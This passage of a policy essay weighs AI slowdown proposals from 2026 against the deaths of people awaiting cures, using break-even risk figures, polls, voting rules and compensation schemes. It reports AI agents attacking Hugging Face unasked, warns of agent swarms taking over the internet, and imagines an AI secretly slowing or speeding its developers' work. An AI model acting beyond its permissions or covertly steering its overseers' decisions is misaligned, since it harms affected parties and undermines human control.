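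A workable exemption would therefore have to depend on what a system can do as well as what its makers intend. Regulators could let laboratories keep training narrow models on scans, protein structures or records of which chemicals are toxic, and let vetted researchers use today's general models under supervision. They would hold back only new general models that were substantially more powerful. Javorsky says that small companies and universities are already building many of the narrow tools she finds most useful, including ones that predict whether a new drug will be toxic and ones that help surgeons see whether they have removed a whole tumour.

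How much such an exemption would help depends on what holds medicine back. If Javorsky is right that medicine mainly lacks data, patients and laboratory space, a slowdown that spared these tools would delay few cures. If Amodei is right that it mainly lacks brilliant researchers, most cures would have to wait for the systems that the slowdown restricts. People with rare diseases might lose the most. A narrow model has little data to learn from when only a few hundred people have a condition, and The Argument describes the hope that thousands of superintelligent scientists could give every rare disease the attention that common ones receive.

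An exemption permits medical research but does not fund it. Javorsky puts spending on superintelligence and its infrastructure at more than $540 billion in 2026, about 75 times the $7.2 billion budget of the National Cancer Institute, the main US government funder of cancer research. She would like more of that money to go to medical tools and to projects like the UK Biobank, which has followed half a million people for about 20 years. But investors who hoped to own a superintelligence would not necessarily pay for mammogram software instead. A government that asked patients to wait would therefore have a good reason to pay for medical research itself.

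An exemption could matter more to the dying man than the launch date. Suppose the exempted tools have a one-in-five chance of producing a treatment for his disease in a year's time. He has a 37% chance of being alive then, so they give him about a 7% chance of rescue. With an immediate launch, he would keep that chance and might also be cured by superintelligence, but the launch would first carry a 20% risk of killing him. If superintelligence took more than about four years to cure him, his chance of rescue would be better under the slowdown. If it took only a year, launching would give him roughly a 30% chance, and he would have good reason to resent the wait.

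## The 2026 proposals to slow down

No government has offered the five-year plan. Most of the slowdowns people proposed in 2026 either were much shorter or had no end date.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone, want a worldwide treaty banning its development for as long as necessary. People close to death would be the first to lose their chance of a cure. If the ban lasted several decades, most people who are healthy today would lose theirs too.

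In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories fear that AI will soon speed up AI research until nobody can understand or control the results, and they say that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They want "the option to buy time" but don't say how much. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the whole letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

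People with very different views on how to use that option could all sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want one soon, or even an indefinite ban. The 25-year-old woman and the dying man could both have signed too, because preparing the tools harms no patient until somebody uses them. But the man would want to know who decides when to use them.

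Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was one of the signatories, and in September he asked the industry to slow down immediately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons: AI has begun to help build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He believes that spending "an extra year or two" on safety work before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

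Amodei made more specific proposals on 30 November. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one, and lets a regulator extend the wait. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. It has also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready.

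On the same day, OpenAI proposed a limit on AI capability instead of a waiting period. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes two principles: superintelligence should not get too far ahead of people, and developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve.

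### How much safety each delay would have to buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how long Anthropic's measures would delay the point when AI can do all AI research by itself. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. The table adds the number of people who would die of ordinary causes during the delay and the break-even risk reduction, using the rule of 0.75 percentage points per year of delay.

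| Proposal | Likely delay | Deaths in that time | Break-even risk reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement | 2–3 days | 0.3–0.5 million | 0.004–0.006 |
| A 14-day wait after each new model | 2 weeks | 2.4 million | 0.03 |
| A 60–90 day wait, required by law | 2 months | 10 million | 0.13 |
| Amodei's extra year or two | 1–2 years | 62–124 million | 0.75–1.5 |
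| A ban that lasted 20 years | 20 years | 1.2 billion | 15 |

The first three delays are medians from a model with very wide ranges, and the 20-year ban is only an illustration. The last two columns assume that launch is delayed by the same amount and that AI would then end all ordinary deaths. Lifland expects the waiting periods to postpone AI that can do nearly all office work by about twice as long, which would double the figures in the waiting-period rows.

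The short waits are easy to justify, since a 60–90 day rule would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the danger from 20% to 19.8%. Critics complain that such waits would achieve too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he needs to stop the car. Häggström optimistically allows for six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, once AI is improving itself in earnest. At 14 days each, the waits would add up to 12 weeks. Lifland estimates only two weeks, presumably because companies would keep improving their systems with older models during the waits.

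Two weeks of this kind could still be worth more than two ordinary weeks, because Anthropic may use the new model for safety and security research during the wait. Its safety researchers would get a head start on the people trying to make the next model more powerful.

Amodei's delay of a year or two needs a bigger reduction in risk to be worthwhile. He claims that it could greatly reduce the risk, but gives no figure for the danger or the reduction. If "greatly" means by half, a one-year delay is worthwhile if the danger exceeds 1.5%, and a two-year delay if it exceeds 3%. Commenting on the employees' letter, Soares wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a "2–20% chance or a 90%+ chance" of destroying civilisation. On those figures, almost everyone who accepts Amodei's claim about safety work should want a two-year delay, and someone who puts the danger at 2% should still want one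 year.

The break-even figures, however, are for a catastrophe that kills everyone, while Amodei is talking about anything going seriously wrong. His example is an attack that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If only one serious failure in ten would kill everyone, the delay would have to lower the chance of serious failure by 7.5 to 15 percentage points, or somewhat less if the smaller disasters also killed many people. Halving the chance of serious failure would then be enough only if it started at 15% to 30% or higher.

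Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to make the risk very small, even with AI helping with the safety research, and expects it to take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown, so that nobody builds dangerous systems until people know "with high confidence" how to make them safe.

### Refusals, rivalry and money

President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown the day after Amodei's September essay. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted a need for some regulation but said people were "bringing up things that won't happen". He wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins with AI wins". The next day, in a phone call with Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, he called the warnings a hoax and said robots would not take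 over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

If the president is right about the robots, even the two-week wait would lose lives and save none. His refusal therefore doesn't show how much danger he would tolerate if he believed in it. Soares, at the other extreme, said that if engineers disagreed about a bridge the way experts disagree about AI, the authorities would close it immediately. The two men's disagreement about the facts is large enough to explain their positions without supposing that one is braver or more patient than the other.

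Rivalry with China would give even someone who took the danger seriously a reason to refuse to slow down. Suppose that a year's delay lowers the risk of catastrophe from an American launch from 20% to 17.4%, but gives a less careful country, whose launch would carry a 40% risk, some chance of launching first. If the chance that the other country launches first is above about 9%, the delay causes more deaths than it prevents. Above 11.5%, the delay makes a catastrophe more likely, so even the most cautious person should oppose it.

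Amodei shares this worry. He says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China and better protecting AI models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures also make it harder for China to agree to a slowdown. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Lifland, by contrast, sees a deal with China as probably unavoidable, because America's lead is far shorter than the many years he thinks safety needs.

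Opponents also doubt the companies' motives. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said Amodei's appeal smacked of "regulatory capture", in which established companies seek rules that hold back newer rivals. He said companies frightened of their own models should slow down without asking permission, and would be liable for the damage if their products made a serious cyberattack possible. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The two objections are hard to reconcile, because rules that bankrupted the leading companies would not protect them from competition.

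Sacks's advice runs into the problem the employees described. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no company could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others. But in November it also sold shares to the public for the first time and released two new frontier models, according to a Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Before the sale, it repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

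Suspicion of Anthropic is a good reason to want somebody else to enforce a slowdown, but a poor reason to reject one, since a company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that Amodei himself warned that people should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. Legislation has largely stalled in Congress. Democrats, whose leaders have called for an AI bill, take control of both chambers in January but may still face resistance from the White House.

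### Where risk tolerance matters

Most of this dispute is about how dangerous AI is, how quickly safety work helps, what China would do and whom to trust. Risk tolerance matters more among people who already want to slow down, because they have to decide when to stop waiting.

Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, expects great benefits from it, and thinks it can be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, would like him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. Universal agreement would remove the worry about authoritarian states, so if Amodei still opposed a pause, he would be accepting some danger for the sake of the benefits, and people could ask him how much danger he would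 accept.

He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". If the danger is 20% now and "very small" means 1%, safety work would have to remove about 78% of the remaining danger each year to get there in two years. At the 13% a year assumed in the government's plan, it would take more than 21 years.

A planner who wanted as many people alive today as possible to survive would stop waiting after about ten years, when the danger had fallen to about 5%. Reducing it to 1% would take nearly 12 more years, during which about 700 million people would die of ordinary causes, and would save only about 340 million expected lives among people alive today. Someone who accepted these forecasts could find the longer wait appalling, or might still support it out of concern for future generations or a feeling that the death of everyone at once is worse than the same number of separate deaths.

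Time preference could also change a person's view of a permanent ban. In Bostrom's now-or-never model, an average person who valued every year of their own life equally would accept up to a 97% chance that launch would kill everyone, so they should oppose the ban even if the chance were 90%. If they discounted the future at 3% a year, their limit would be 44%, and they should support the ban at that same 90% risk. Both limits assume that a successful launch gives people 1,400 years of life. Soares would dispute that assumption because he thinks AI could wipe people out much more easily than it could cure their ageing.

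### People who would die during the delay

The employees wrote that AI "could help create a dramatically better future", but that this was not guaranteed. They did not mention cures or the people who might die before cures arrive. One signatory, an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy, did address those deaths, telling accelerationist followers that they shared the goal of "eliminating death and disease" and promising to fight against pausing forever.

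Amodei comes closer than most to acknowledging the harm of waiting. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a two-year delay would mean that two more years' worth of patients die, like his father, shortly before a cure arrives.

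Under the slowdown he offers those patients, AI would keep improving. Companies would go on training models, and he says that progress "will still seem fast". Doctors and researchers could also keep using existing models, much as they could under an exemption for medicine. He favors slowing down now rather than in 2023 because researchers can learn far more from today's models than from the weak ones of three years ago, a reason similar to Bostrom's case for a late, short pause. A late pause also helps patients because it doesn't hold up AI development in the years before it.

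Amodei says that coordinated pacing would let developers spend time on safety work without losing their commercial advantage, since their competitors would slow down as well. But the proposals would do little for the man with a year to live, who has a 37% chance of surviving a one-year delay and a 14% chance of surviving a two-year delay.

OpenAI's limit on AI ability might harm patients less than a fixed-length delay, depending on how capable an AI must be to cure them. If many systems about as capable as the best human scientists could do it, companies could build those systems and stop there for a while, and patients would lose little. If curing ageing takes something far beyond human understanding, patients would have to wait until society raised the limit. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, so cures that depend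 on superintelligence might never come.

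## Consent, voting and compensation

Neither the man with a year to live nor the 25-year-old woman has a say in any of these proposals. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that they should. He imagines riding in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead starts to rise. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver did at least ask. Häggström writes that Sam Altman has asked very few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives a new AI model might put at risk.

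Häggström asks for collective consent, given through elections that centre on AI risk, by voters who understand it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population". He doesn't want to give everyone a veto like a patient's right to refuse treatment, because that would amount to a ban on every project that affects many people. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom he cites, holds that anything weaker than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals can't opt out.

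### Objections to asking everyone

The dying man could reply that nobody asked him about waiting, either. A simple majority rule would treat launching and waiting alike, but requiring a "solid majority" to launch favours waiting. If that means two-thirds, 34% of people can keep the other 66% waiting. The best defence of the higher bar is that people can end a delay whenever they change their minds, while nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone. But the man's death can't be undone either, so he loses his chance to reconsider if he dies during the delay.

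Decker objects in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people endanger one another all the time. A commuter may run somebody over, and a friend may pass on the flu. Häggström accepts this and adds that even crossing a street has a minute chance of causing a global disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He would not object to an AI model with a 10^−30 chance of ending civilisation. The size of the danger therefore matters, and so does who benefits. Drivers who endanger each other all get to drive, whereas an early launch would endanger the healthy woman mainly for the sake of people who can't wait.

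Future people and the world's roughly two billion children can't vote. Living voters would have to decide for them, and might approve a launch that their great-grandchildren would have vetoed. Häggström cares about future generations, but he has come to see arguments about them as "an impractical detour", because AI threatens people alive now.

Few important decisions have had the legitimacy he demands. In 1945, Manhattan Project physicists secretly tested the first nuclear bomb, although their calculations had not fully ruled out that it would ignite the atmosphere. No institution could hold a world vote on AI, and billions of people live under governments that don't hold free elections. Requiring such a vote before launch would work much like the ban that Häggström says goes too far. National elections and referendums would provide a weaker kind of consent, but they are possible. Donald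 Trump, who refused a slowdown, won an election, though it was not about AI.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, also calls for public support. It seeks a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon among the signatories.

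Since the statement requires both scientific agreement that a system is safe and public support, the public could not approve a system that scientists thought unsafe, even if people were desperate for cures. The public could also block a safe system forever merely because it disliked the idea. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says the statement is not a ban in the usual sense and simply proposes adequate safety measures. His description leaves out the requirement for public support. The statement also doesn't specify how strong that support must be, or in which countries.

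Voters would have to decide how much danger to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI. His own is 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström, who borrows the term, does not give his own figure, but warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, the total chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases.

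### What polls show

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summed it up by saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure counts everyone except the 5% who wanted it "as quickly as possible", and the detailed results are less lopsided. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the pollster Bryson Gillette, covers 2,000 adults who answered online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 64% thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should build it only after showing that it was safe and controllable. Another 16% had mixed views, and 16% supported development under current conditions.

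In the same poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, according to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The pause had no stated length or downside, so respondents could support it without considering that people might die waiting. When asked separately about benefits, 83% said curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts. Only 58% said ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22% called it a bad one.

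Other polls on the pace of AI also leave out the drawbacks of slowing down. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a campaign document, reports that 1,004 likely American voters preferred human control to speed by eight to one, and that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited for now. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds of Australians think AI is moving too fast. The poll surveyed 2,010 adults in January, according to *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026).

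*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a survey of 933 Australians that stated the odds: 80% would support a ten-year delay to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority supported even delays of 50 years, though many of them would not live to see the end of one.

If a catastrophe would kill everyone and AI would otherwise end all ordinary deaths, the ten-year delay leads to more deaths than launching at once. Launching at once would kill 410 million people on average, while waiting would result in about 660 million deaths, nearly all from ordinary causes. The delay saves lives if AI would prevent fewer than about six in ten of those ordinary deaths. The 80% may therefore be very cautious, care about future generations, or doubt that AI would save so many people.

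When a second survey question specified the benefits as solving climate change and living 20 years longer, half the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe. In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström guesses that an average person would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance of living to age 1,000.

For someone with 40 years left, gaining 20 more would justify a risk of up to 33% if only life expectancy mattered. Explaining a refusal at 1% by risk aversion alone would take a curvature of about 0.975 in Bostrom's formula, far above the 0.26 he uses. Concern for humanity could explain the refusal, but only in someone who valued humanity's survival at more than 1,900 years of their own life. Many respondents probably do care a great deal about humanity, and others may not have believed the offer. People also answer differently when a question mentions no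 benefits. In the same survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, which carries a one-in-30-million risk of death per flight.

Other polls ask people how dangerous they think AI is. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 25% of 3,543 Australians saw a risk of human extinction from AI within 20 years. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters by The Argument in May and June 2026. Of these, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named it as one of their two most important issues. Either many people give that answer lightly, or they think their vote could do little about it. Both possibilities make it harder to treat an opinion poll as consent.

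Older people are warier of AI than younger people, although self-interest alone should make them want it soonest. Of the Americans who opposed superhuman AI under current conditions, 45% were 55 or over, while 39% of its supporters were under 35. Roy Morgan also found older Australians more sceptical of AI. The American supporters were more often men, technology workers and daily users of AI, so their age may matter less than their familiarity with it. Older people may also be thinking of their grandchildren, or may not expect AI to cure them. Neither Noetel nor Bryson Gillette breaks the answers down by health, so their results can't show whether dying people want an earlier launch.

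None of these polls separates risk tolerance from beliefs about danger. Noetel's survey comes closest because it fixes the odds, but respondents could still disagree about whether to believe them and how much harm a delay would do. In a better survey, researchers would tell everyone that the danger is 20%, that five years of work would halve it and that 310 million people would die during the wait. They would then change one number at a time and ask about each person's age and health. University of Maryland researchers have shown how to inform people first. Before asking 1,202 Americans about autonomous weapons in 2025, they gave respondents a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, which experts from both camps had checked. Afterwards, 74% supported a treaty banning such weapons.

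### Three groups and one date

Even knowing exactly what everyone wants would not determine the launch date. Suppose the voters form three equal groups. People like the 82-year-old widow want to launch now, people like the 45-year-old teacher want to wait nine years, and people like the 25-year-old want to wait 13. These are their best delays, rounded, if the danger starts at 50%, safety work removes 10% of it each year and everyone is purely selfish. The table shows how long each person could expect to live under four ways of choosing the date.

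| Rule | Delay | The 25-year-old | The teacher | The widow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 9 years | 980 years | 909 years | 372 years |
| Average of the three dates | 7.3 years | 960 years | 903 years | 435 years |
| Average, with the widow's date counted twice | 5.5 years | 925 years | 884 years | 511 years |
| Best prospects for whoever has the worst | None | 700 years | 700 years | 700 years |

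Launching in nine years wins a majority vote against any other date. The teacher and the 25-year-old prefer it to anything earlier, and the teacher and the widow prefer it to anything later. But the vote doesn't reflect how much each person has at stake. The widow loses 328 years of life expectancy compared with an immediate launch, while the 25-year-old loses only 16 compared with her own best date.

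Counting the widow's date twice treats her as the worst off because she has the fewest years left. This weighting happens to give almost the same date as maximising the three people's total life expectancy. A planner who thought the young were worse off, because they have lived less, would count the 25-year-old's date twice and wait almost nine years.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the 25-year-old claimed to want a 30-year delay, the average would come to 13 years, which is what she actually wants. The widow can't counter this by exaggerating too, because nobody can ask for a launch earlier than today. Under majority voting, the 25-year-old would gain nothing by exaggerating, since nine years would still win.

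Häggström's demand for a solid majority could lead to a longer wait than this vote. By year 9, the teacher's group and the widow's group, which made up two-thirds of the original voters, would both agree to launch. But only about a third of the widow's group would still be alive, so just 57% of the survivors would agree. If launch needed the consent of two-thirds of living people, it would have to wait until year 13, when the 25-year-old's group would agree. Under any rule that counts only survivors, people who wanted to hurry lose their votes as they die.

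### Compensating people for a delay

A government that made the widow wait could try to compensate her. Economists often judge a public project by whether those who gain from it could fully compensate those who lose. That test can work for a motorway, but many of the people who lose from a delay will die before the safer launch.

Cash could compensate people for only a small part of what they would lose. At the official American value of $10 million a life, compensating the 62 million people who die in a year would cost $620 trillion, several times the world's annual output. A much smaller payment might still matter to a dying man who wants to provide for his children. But nobody could tell whom AI would have saved, so the money would have to go to old and ill people in general.

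Better medicine would compensate them in kind. For a nine-year delay to be as good for the widow as an immediate launch, her yearly risk of dying would have to fall from 12.5% to about 5.4% for the whole wait, as if she were 12 years younger. That would be hard for ordinary medicine to achieve, though ageing research might one day achieve part of it. Under the government's five-year plan, the dying man's mortality hazard would have to fall from 1 to about 0.024 a year, so in practice he would need a cure.

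New money for research would also help the wrong people. A grant this year might produce a treatment in ten years, when the man and probably the widow would be dead. Paying for treatments that already exist would help people sooner. Research on ageing is still worth funding, because it would make waiting less deadly for everyone who is middle-aged now, and it carries almost no risk of extinction. But a large budget might not bring results quickly, since governments have rarely been able to buy medical breakthroughs on demand.

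Cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them, could in principle restore everything the dying man would lose through a delay. Nobody has yet revived a preserved person. If the method had a 5% chance of working after a safe launch, it would raise his chance of a long life under the five-year plan from 0.6% to about 5%. It would have to work about 89% of the time to match the 80% chance he would get from an immediate launch if cures followed at once. Cheaper cryonics is therefore poor compensation, although a man with no better option might want it. Preserving everyone who dies in a year would cost $620 billion even at $10,000 each, which is less than current prices.

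Compensation is impossible in the other direction, because an early launch that killed everyone would leave nobody to pay the 25-year-old and no 25-year-old to receive the money. A society that chooses delay can at least do something for the people it harms. That is a reason to lean towards waiting when the arguments are otherwise close, provided the government actually pays.

### Safety work that takes no extra time

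Some measures don't create losers of this kind. If extra research cut the danger from 20% to 10% without moving the launch date, the dying man and the 25-year-old would both have a 90% chance of surviving launch instead of 80%. A government could hire more safety researchers, protect AI models from theft and have independent experts test systems while developers are still building them. Nine in ten Australians in Noetel's survey said safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers would increase their trust in AI.

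Faster safety research would also bring people's preferred dates closer together. The table gives each person's best delay when the danger starts at 50%.

| Danger removed each year | The widow | The teacher | The 25-year-old | Gap between youngest and oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 9.4 years | 12.7 years | 12.7 years |
| 20% | 1.5 years | 7.3 years | 9.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 3.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |

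When safety research is fast, even the widow gains from a short wait, and the 25-year-old has little reason to insist on a long one. At 20% a year, a majority would vote for a delay of 7.3 years, and the widow's life expectancy under that vote would be 511 years instead of 372. Doubling the speed of safety research would therefore help her more than replacing the majority vote with a simple average of the dates.

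Such work can still delay a launch unintentionally. If a company moves its best engineers from building AI to making it safe, the launch may slip, and each day of delay could lead to up to 170,000 deaths. Tests that begin only after a system is finished also delay its launch. Progress on safety may instead tempt a company to launch sooner, which the widow would welcome and the 25-year-old might not. Someone who is certain that AI is harmless will think the money spent on this work is wasted, though he loses only his share of the taxes.

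An AI system that serves many people could treat this work as common ground and help any of them find flaws in a safety test, protect a laboratory's models or speed up a drug trial. It could also refuse to help with shortcuts that make launch more dangerous without making it happen sooner, since these would leave the man, the widow and the 25-year-old all worse off.

The launch date is different because a system that secretly slowed its developers' work on the grounds that humanity ought to wait, or sped it up because patients were dying, would impose one group's choice on the others without asking anybody. If the widow asks the system when launch should come, it can work out the best date for her, show her how much her granddaughter would lose if that date were chosen, and leave the decision to them and everyone else.
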